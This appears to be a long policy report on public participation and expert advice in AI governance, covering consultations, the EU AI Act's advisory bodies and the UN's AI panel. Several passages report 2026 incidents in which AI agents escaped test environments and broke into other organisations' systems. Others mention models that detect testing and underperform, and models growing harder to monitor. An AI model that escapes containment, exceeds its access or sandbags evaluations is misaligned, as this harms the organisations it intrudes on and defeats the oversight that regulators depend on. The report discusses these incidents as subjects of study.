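Individuals made up a large share of respondents in the US, but Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the people who replied were mostly insiders with a stake in the argument over open models. The agency announced the consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in an official register that few people read, and it asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. In Colombia, the ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the invitation, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia tried harder, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables.

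The Colombian ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and built them into the final text. It published that text six days after the consultation closed, which was long enough to read the 73 comments, but the text kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes that came from the public. In the US, the agency reported that it had asked for comments but didn't show how they affected its conclusions.

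Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on a scale of participation that runs from informing people to giving them the final decision, much like Arnstein's ladder. They judged that all three governments had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their replies, but that none had been responsive. That last judgement seems harsh on Australia. Its report listed what people had said and what the government planned to do about it, and the government set up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards after several submissions asked for specialised oversight. However, companies and trade associations sent many of the submissions, so the government could have been responding mainly to them. The most visible result of consulting the public was the expert group, which worked until September 2024.

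People seem to expect consultations to have little effect. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of citizens in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

### The charge of window dressing

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticised AI companies' public input exercises in a speech summarised in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She said that the companies choose the questions and keep control of the decision, and that some of their exercises use narrow samples or exclude people who know nothing about AI. She asked whether a process can ever amount to democratic oversight when the organisation it is meant to govern commissions it, or whether that organisation is just seeking legitimacy.

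The Stanford forums recruited people to match the population, so her complaint about samples mostly doesn't apply to them, but her complaint about questions does. Meta lists two guiding questions for the industry forum, "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both assume that companies will sell agents, and the second could also serve as market research. At the forum on AI glasses, participants were asked who should control what the glasses record, which assumes that people will wear them. Participants in such an event can reject a feature, but they have no obvious way to say that they don't want the product.

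The human rights lawyer Jonathan van Geuns goes further in *Beyond the Façade* (2025), calling much of participation in AI governance "participation-washing", in which companies and governments collect criticism, publish it in a harmless form and carry on as before. He wants public boards with the power to veto uses of AI, and proposes to judge any exercise by asking whether it redistributed power, shifted the authority to decide or led to material changes. He examines no particular exercise, so his essay offers useful tests but doesn't show that anyone has failed them. An exercise can also pass one test and fail another. A company might redesign its glasses because of a poll, which would count as uptake, but keep all its power over the next design and remain free to ignore the next poll.

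### What companies and organisers reply

Companies and organisers mostly answer that the forums are useful, without claiming that they amount to control. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said technology serves people better when it is based on their feedback and expectations. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that involving the public builds trust and helps to align AI with society's values. The lab planned another industry forum for 2026, with more companies. It had promised from the start, in its *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, to make the findings public.

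The strongest point in this reply is that the results were published, so anyone can compare Meta's glasses with the finding that 85.5% of participants wanted them to record only on command. A company that used the forums only for show would be taking a risk, because critics could quote the figures against it.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping the results advisory. The forum's 503 participants came from two countries, but people in many others use the same companies' products. The participants were also unelected and can't be voted out. Chwalisz calls these experiments important building blocks, so she objects to treating them as sufficient, not to the experiments themselves.

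The replies are weakest on what public input has changed. After the industry forum, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said its findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", meaning that the public had endorsed what Cohere was already doing. Cohere may have judged the public's priorities correctly, but findings that confirmed its plans didn't change them. Meta's summary of the forum describes what participants wanted but names no product that Meta changed in response.

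The strongest claim of an effect on decisions comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs Weval, a project that tests models on matters such as moral reasoning and cultural competence, where people with different backgrounds may disagree about the right answer. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* states that in 2025 these tests influenced how developers tuned their models, made safety decisions and planned releases. If so, this is the kind of uptake that critics say is missing. But this is an organiser's account of decisions that other organisations made in private. To check it, an outsider would need to know which model changed and what the developer had originally planned.

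### What would count as evidence of uptake

Decision-makers should at least publish a response to each recommendation, saying whether they accept all of it, part of it or none of it, and giving a reason and a date. For Snohomish County, that would mean 35 responses, which would take the council's staff a few days. Even a list of rejections would help, because participants and the public could judge the reasons. But a government can accept proposals and then rewrite them, as France's did, so someone also has to check a year or two later whether it kept its promises.

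Written answers don't show what would have been decided without public input. Stanford surveys its participants before and after a forum to see whether deliberation changed their minds, and it could do the same with the companies. Before a forum on agents, each company would give the lab a written plan, stating for instance how large a payment must be before its agent asks permission. Afterwards the lab would publish the plan next to the company's final decision. If companies worried about revealing their plans to competitors, the lab could wait until the product was on sale. Governments can do this more easily, since many of them already publish a draft first. They only have to mark what they changed and say which comments persuaded them.

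A change is stronger evidence that public input mattered if the decision-maker had a reason to avoid it. If a company adds a label telling people that they are talking to an agent, it may have done so because of the forum, a new law or a competitor. If it gives up a profitable feature that most participants rejected, and no law required this, the forum is a much more likely explanation. The recommendation also has to be specific enough that people can tell whether the decision-maker followed it. In Snohomish County, the proposal for an oversight board with residents on it is the best test of whether the council was listening, because people can check whether the board was set up. The county could claim to be considering its budget without doing anything new.

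## How does the European Union divide work between experts and stakeholders?

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI in all 27 member states, created one advisory body for independent scientists and another for companies, campaigners and other organised interests. Both advise officials who can order a developer to hand over documents and can take a model off the market. The Snohomish County assembly, by contrast, wanted technical experts, residents and county employees to sit together on one oversight board.

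### Who answers to whom

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. According to the legal text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. So the officials who investigate AI companies work for the same institution that is trying to build up Europe's AI industry.

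On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The 36-person team was the Office's evaluation unit.

National governments have their own body, the AI Board, which coordinates how they apply the Act and advises the Commission. The country holding the rotating presidency of the EU Council has chaired it, most recently Ireland. Future chairs will be elected for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on a warning from the scientists, but doesn't need its approval.

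The Commission appointed the two advisory bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, on 1 June 2026. Neither body reports to the other or can give orders to the AI Office. In Arnstein's terms, both advise officials, who make the decisions.

### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission chose the panel's 60 experts after an open call for applicants with a PhD or equivalent experience. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and most work in academia, according to the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the selection rules. Each member state should have at least one national on the panel if it has a qualified applicant, and no more than three. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The members recommend a chair, but the Commission makes the appointment,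 and it chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Act also forbids them to take instructions from anyone. They must declare their interests, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. However, the contract rule applies to the expert's own contracts and doesn't expressly cover an employer's dependence on a developer. For example, a testing organisation may rely on a developer for access to models. Officials would have to spot that dependence in the expert's declaration.

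The panel helps the AI Office design tests and advises it on which models carry "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come with the most capable models and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

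If the panel needs information that a company hasn't published, the member leading the task (the rapporteur) can ask the AI Office to demand it, provided at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) agrees. The Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, may see what the company sends.

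### How the panel raises an alarm

The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. It works as follows:

1. Members come to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. They can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. They write down the facts and their reasons, and name a contact at the company.
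3. The whole panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, which means 31 votes if there are 60.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office over a secure connection.
5. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has received it.
6. The Office either closes the alert or uses its powers. It can demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce the risk, and in serious cases it can restrict or recall the model. It must inform the AI Board first.
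7. If the Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert therefore guarantees a decision but not an investigation. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The implementing regulation requires the Office to explain why it refuses a request for information, but not why it closes an alert. Its list of what the Commission must publish does not mention alerts either. Since panel members are sworn to confidentiality, the Office could dismiss a warning from the panel without the public finding out.

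The two-week limit is still useful. OpenAI gave nearly four weeks' notice that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. If the panel had voted within a week of such a notice, the Office would have had to respond before the release. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. This power comes from a second regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

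Two details of the procedure could discourage alerts. Few members are allowed to see a company's confidential documents, so most of the panel may have to vote on evidence they haven't read. And the Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative seem to do so unpaid.

The second regulation also lets the Commission appoint panel members directly as evaluators to test a model on its behalf. Their access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and anything the company's own employees can see. A company can object that an evaluator isn't independent, but it can't end the appointment itself. This answers Gyges's objection to METR, whose access depends on Anthropic's permission. But the EU's evaluators have to keep what they learn confidential, so the public may hear less from them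 than from METR.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's first substantial work followed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

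On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to discuss the incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had contributed questions to the requests by its next regular meeting on 23 November. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

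The Commission says it used the panel's questions, which is some evidence of uptake. But it hasn't said which ones they were, and most regulators would have asked whether their own territory was affected. Another question looks more like the work of specialists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject from the October meeting. However, officials could have put that subject on the agenda because they were already worried about it, so the question may not have come from the panel.

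The Commission's account doesn't mention a qualified alert, and the AI Office didn't need one, because it can question companies on its own authority. Suggesting questions is quicker for the panel than drafting an alert and winning 31 votes. But it creates no deadline, and outsiders have little way to tell whether officials ignored the panel's best ideas.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

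The Commission may also find that the law is too narrow, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori says that the Act is a product law built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission, however, says that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If Gori's doubts are justified, the Office might be unable to do much about a dangerous model still in the laboratory, even if the panel warned about it.

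Experts also can't warn about an incident they haven't heard of. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. In November, several campaign groups wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The AI Office has 36 people in its evaluation unit and could use the panel's help with this, but the experts have other jobs.

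### The Advisory Forum

The Forum is much larger and advises on the whole Act, not just on general-purpose models. The Commission picked its 174 members from more than 700 applications. *Article 67* of the Act requires the membership to include industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, and to balance commercial with non-commercial interests and small companies with others. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards bodies have permanent seats.

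| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for selection | Expertise and independence from AI providers | Expertise and a balance of interests |
| May members work for an AI company? | Not for a provider | Yes |
| Who chooses the leaders? | The Commission, after the members recommend them | The members |
| Can it start work without a request? | Yes, on an alert | The Act mentions only opinions on request |
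| What must the Commission do? | Decide on an alert within two weeks | Consult it on technical standards |

A company representative is in the Forum to speak for her side, so her lack of independence isn't a failure. This avoids the confusion between expertise and values that caused Google's council to fail.

At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based predictions to businesses, represents commercial ones. The commercial co-chair has to speak for both companies that build AI and companies that buy it, although the two groups often want different rules.

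The AI Office also chose the subjects for discussion, presenting those on which it might want advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which people use as friends or partners, or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Act gives the Forum no equivalent of the panel's alert, but the Forum must publish an annual report on its activities, which members could use to object that they had not been consulted on an issue.

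The Forum has a firmer role in technical standards, which detail how companies can comply with the law. Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Commission must consult the Forum when it asks standards bodies to write a standard and when it drafts its own specifications. A standard can set a risk threshold, such as how many errors a hiring program may make, and the Forum's non-commercial members have a right to comment on that threshold.

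The full Forum's size will limit what it can do. If each of the 174 members spoke for two minutes, one round would take almost six hours, and the Act requires only two meetings a year. Most of the work will have to happen in sub-groups, where the balance of interests could easily be lost because a campaign group with two employees can't attend as many of them as a large company can.

Civil society groups also had to wait for their seats, because the Commission appointed no one until ten months after the Act's rules on these bodies began to apply in August 2025. A group of 35 organisations and researchers asked for a timetable and described the Forum as civil society's only formal way to be heard on how the Act is carried out, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*.

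### Nobody chosen by lot

The Forum's members, like the panel's, must have recognised expertise in AI. That rules out most of the people the Act is meant to protect. A trade union with a seat could represent a nurse whose hospital uses AI to set her shifts, but her experience of those shifts wouldn't qualify her for a seat of her own. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out when the Act was becoming law that it has no definitive provision for involving the public directly in its implementation. She noted that the Forum's sub-groups could include members of the public, but nothing requires them to.

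Ordinary people can still reply to the Commission's open consultations, such as the current one on a template for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights. They also elect the European Parliament, which helped write the Act, and the national governments that sit on the AI Board. But the question of how an AI companion should behave rarely decides an election, and open consultations mostly reach insiders.

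Since 2022 the European Commission has consulted citizens chosen by lot through European Citizens' Panels, on subjects including food waste and energy efficiency. Each panel brings together about 150 people from all 27 EU countries, a third of them aged 16 to 25, for three weekends of discussion supported by interpreters and invited experts. A 2023 panel on virtual worlds, a technology that most people had barely used, made 23 recommendations, which the Commission took into account in its strategy on the subject.

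AI companions would be a good topic for a citizens' panel. If a company's chatbot tells a lonely 15-year-old that it loves him, psychologists can study whether this makes him more isolated, and lawyers can say whether current rules allow it. But it is a value judgement whether Europe should accept some extra isolation among teenagers in return for comfort to others, and a parent or a 16-year-old is as well qualified to make it as a member of the Forum. Citizens also don't have a product to sell or an organisation's position to defend. The EU already has the recruiters, interpreters and 24-language format needed to run the panel.

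A citizens' panel would be much less useful in a case like the one against OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert, while a panel's three weekends of meetings usually take a couple of months, plus time to recruit people. The companies' replies may contain trade secrets and details that would help hackers, which even most of the scientists can't legally see. Whether a company broke the law should also depend on the evidence rather than on the opinions of 150 people.

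There are also objections to using a citizens' panel for broader questions. The Commission would choose the question and could ignore the answer, as it can with its other advisers. A panel of 150 people could include only a few from most countries, and its members would not be accountable to voters. Campaign groups might reasonably worry that officials would use the citizens' views to dismiss theirs, particularly on technical standards, where a few weekends aren't enough for panel members to find a loophole that a company's lawyers have spent months working on.

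These objections are good reasons not to involve citizens in individual investigations or let them replace the Forum. They are weaker against an occasional panel on a question that will still matter in a year, such as AI companions. The Commission has already held a citizens' panel on virtual worlds, and it could organise this one without changing the AI Act. It could send the panel's recommendations to both advisory bodies, so that the scientists could check the factual claims and the Forum could point out practical problems. It could then publish a response to each recommendation.

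## Can experts and citizens both be heard at the global level?

The European Commission can fine an AI company or take its model off the market, so its advisers know whom they have to persuade. The United Nations has neither power, but it has set up two bodies to inform decisions about AI. The UN Panel's 40 experts assess the evidence, and governments and others discuss it at a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies can only influence governments, most of which don't have the expertise to test an advanced model themselves.

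### How the two bodies work

Governments promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The UN General Assembly set their rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Each year the Panel must summarise existing AI research in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means it can describe options but not recommend one. It can also publish briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. Neither body may deal with military AI.

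More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five UN regions, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Guterres said the Panel would enable all countries, whatever their technological capacity, "to engage on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026).

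The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Panel presents its report there, and two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary of the discussion. The Dialogue can't make binding decisions. In 2027 its co-chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

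### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had three months to write its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026. Its main conclusion is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The Panel (2026) calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time they have it.

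One cause is that developers control much of the evidence. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and each sets its own risk thresholds. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may also detect when they are being tested and perform below their actual ability.

The report covers much more than the safety of advanced models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI. Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has at least 7 million speakers, but machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

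The Panel also names seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. One is AI's effect on jobs. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect. Another is whether existing rules and voluntary standards for AI work.

The campaign group Manushya Foundation called the report a "citation collage" and argued that nobody can write a politically neutral report about a technology owned by a handful of billionaires. By contrast, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised it because experts from different countries had agreed on so much so quickly. The Panel has two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Even a cautious account of the facts from such a group could be useful to governments that distrust each other's scientists, though ministers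 will still need to get policy advice elsewhere.

### The brief on loss of control

The Panel published its first brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. It uses "loss of control" to mean that people can't dependably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. In the Panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could produce loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

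The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is a good argument for a global body. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel made no recommendations, but it described methods from other dangerous industries, such as incident reporting in aviation.

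Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the Panel's choice of case and to how it described the case. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left its rules weak or unenforced. They argue that calling this a loss of control presents a company's negligence as a technical mystery and draws attention away from holding the company responsible for the harm.

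The Panel acknowledged the company's part in the incident. It said in its press release that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and the brief discusses liability, although mostly its difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm. But the critics are right that emphasis matters, because a minister with little time may act only on the first page. She may fund research on training methods if that page is about misaligned goals, or change the law on damages if it is about negligence.

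Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint about the preliminary report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The report's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but leaves out the people who design and train them. Yet he notes that the report attributes one kind of harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Both criticisms support Jasanoff's argument that the public should be able to challenge the questions experts start from. Governments can ask the Panel to take on new tasks, but the resolution gives members of the public no way to do so.

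### A faster panel with fewer checks

The UN designed its AI panel differently from the earlier scientific panels on climate change (the IPCC) and biodiversity (IPBES). Oweke compares the three in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He works for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

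| | UN Panel on AI | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does an assessment take? | One year | Six to seven years | Three years |
| Do governments help to choose the questions? | They can suggest tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Do governments review drafts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do governments approve the summary? | No | Yes, line by line | Yes |
| Who sets the rules of procedure? | The Panel's own chairs | All member governments | All member governments |

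A six-year assessment would be useless for much of AI. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, systems would be able to complete tasks more than a thousand times longer after six years.

Slowness has advantages, though. Many people check the drafts. The Panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" about two months after the events it described, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A government that has approved a summary line by line also can't easily dismiss it later. But governments can use their right of approval to weaken or delay a report, and Oweke says approving the IPCC's reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

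When governments negotiated the resolution, developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding the Panel's administration and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. The final resolution provided only for "due consideration" of governments' nominees and let the Panel set its own working methods.

Both sides had good reasons. A country with no AI laboratory depends on the Panel far more than the United States does, so it could reasonably want a say in what the Panel studies. But a government that spies on its citizens with AI could use the same influence to keep surveillance out of the report. If governments proposed questions in public and the experts alone wrote the answers, countries without laboratories would get most of the say they want, with little risk of a government keeping surveillance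 out of the report. The Panel is already close to this arrangement, because it has offered to take on tasks from governments and doesn't need their approval for its findings.

### Independence from companies and donors

Governments found it easier to agree that the Panel should be independent of the technology industry. Even so, Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. The EU doesn't let anyone who works for an AI provider join its Scientific Panel. The UN requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and, if appointed, while they serve, but it doesn't have to publish these disclosures.

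Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make that secrecy their main complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The Panel's preliminary report acknowledges support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she isn't hostile to the idea.

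In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it had been assessing. If the members' declarations were public, readers could judge how much any such ties matter.

Four members can't outvote the other 36, and people inside large companies may know things about AI that academics don't. But when a report aims for broad consensus, every member has some chance to soften a sentence, and the Panel hasn't published records of who asked for which change. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to advanced models and catastrophic risks, which are the research interests of some of its best-known members. The Panel may have good reasons for these priorities, but it hasn't explained how it chose them.

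Before the General Assembly set the rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed two advisory councils for the experts, one for industry and one for civil society. The councils would have given companies and campaigners a channel to the scientists that was clearly separate from the experts' work. The resolution created no such councils, so the Dialogue is the main place for these groups.

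### Who could speak in Geneva

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The co-chairs spent months before the Dialogue consulting people online, in person and in writing. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. The co-chairs also asked what the Dialogue could add to the many existing AI meetings. This was a better start than most open consultations make, but it is unclear how much the suggestions affected the meeting.

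In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups found that many participants in Geneva had little chance to speak directly with governments. They also thought that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. Several of their requests for 2027 are practical: help with visas, clear confirmation for anyone on the list of speakers, two weeks' notice of changes to a panel's format, and another way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get a turn to speak. A late visa can keep an activist from a poorer country out of the discussion, however good her argument is.

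Aneja and Gupta have a more basic objection. They argue that researchers and campaigners have documented many of AI's harms for years, so another forum for discussing them is of limited use unless somebody has to act. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from well-established harms, and to work towards enforceable limits on those harms. The Dialogue can't impose such limits, but its co-chairs could at least include that distinction in their summary.

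The United States largely stayed away. This greatly limits what the Dialogue can achieve, since most of the leading AI companies are American and the US government has more power over them than any other. Other governments can't do much about how an American company trains a model, but they can still agree on rules for how companies sell and use AI in their own countries. Smaller countries may even benefit from discussing these rules without the US dominating the meeting.

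### The proposed Citizens' Track

The resolution invites "all relevant stakeholders" to the Dialogue, but it reserves no place for ordinary people chosen by lot. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to change this. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and the British nonprofit Connected by Data runs it for now. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, summarises the plan, which asks different things of three groups:

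1. Organisers would hold community assemblies in many countries, using shared materials, so that people could learn about AI and discuss how it affects them.
2. The leaders of UN meetings and AI summits would create "docking points", set times and places at which officials would have to consider what the assemblies had concluded.
3. Funders would pay for the local assemblies and for the staff and institutions needed to connect them to global meetings, including discussions between citizens of different countries.

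Under a separate proposal, a single global assembly would consider how fast AI should advance. The Citizens' Track would instead start locally, which suits AI's many local effects. Sasha Luccioni of the Sustainable AI Group told UN News (2026) that anyone with a phone can benefit from AI to some extent, while the harm from data centres is "very, very local".

Medical translation shows what local assemblies could add to the Panel's work. The Panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes uses in a language until somebody has adapted and tested it for that language. But a clinic in northern Ethiopia may have no interpreter, and a patient there may prefer a translation that is sometimes wrong to none at all. The people who use the clinic are best placed to judge how many errors are worth accepting in the meantime.

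The campaign takes its model from climate politics. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by a lottery that aimed to reflect the world's population, discussed the climate crisis online and presented a declaration at the UN climate talks in Glasgow. Negotiators did not have to respond to the declaration, so they could carry on as before. A docking point is meant to prevent this, but unless officials must respond to each recommendation, it will only give an assembly a better time to present them.

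Starting locally also has disadvantages. Hundreds of community assemblies would include far more people than a global assembly of 100, which would have one member for roughly every 80 million people and could not represent each country well. But the community assemblies may discuss different questions, and whoever summarises their results would have much the same power as the person who drafts an expert report. Assemblies would also be easiest to hold where funders are generous and people can criticise the government safely, so the countries with the most repressive uses of AI might contribute least.

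The plan is still at an early stage. The campaign took part in a day of side events in Geneva, and in September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for running the assemblies.

### How well the parts connect

The link from the experts to governments is the strongest so far, because the resolution requires the Panel to present its report at the Dialogue. The General Assembly can also question the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, and it held a briefing on the Panel on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). However, the report came out only five days before the Geneva meeting. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page offered the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, even though the Panel criticises the neglect of most of the world's languages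 in AI.

Governments can influence the Panel in return by suggesting tasks, and the Panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account. Organised groups can reach governments through consultations, but neither the Dialogue's co-chairs nor the governments have to reply. Ordinary citizens have no formal link to either body. The Panel may consult outside experts informally. A farmer who knows that an AI tool gives bad advice about her soil could count as an expert under Collins and Evans's definition, but the Panel would have to invite her.

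Citizens have a better chance of being heard at the 2027 Dialogue. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to take into account contributions from other stakeholders, as well as the summaries of earlier meetings, when they seek agreement on the "common understandings". Community assemblies could therefore send in their recommendations without any change to the UN's rules. Time is short, because the Panel's next annual report and the second Dialogue are both due in May, and in September the campaign was still designing its toolkit. A few assemblies on one narrow question, such as medical translation, would be more realistic than a worldwide exercise. The co-chairs could then publish the recommendations alongside the governments' replies.

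## When do expert review and public participation get in each other's way?

Community assemblies have about five months to prepare for the UN's next Global Dialogue, but a company about to release a model may give the public less than four weeks' notice and keep much of the evidence secret. Even with enough time and full access, citizens would depend on experts to explain the evidence, and might then reach a conclusion that most experts reject.

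### Speed

Snohomish County's assembly met on three weekends, but eleven months passed between the council's vote to support it and the assembly's final recommendations. France's climate convention took about eight months from its first session to its final vote, and still ran short of time. People outside the convention sent more than 1,000 suggestions online, according to Ter-Minassian, but the members couldn't consider them thoroughly.

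AI can change a great deal in much less time than that. On 20 April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey that included a question about how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of just over three hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. This was double the earlier record and already above the public's median forecast for December, so an assembly briefed in April would have needed a new briefing in May.

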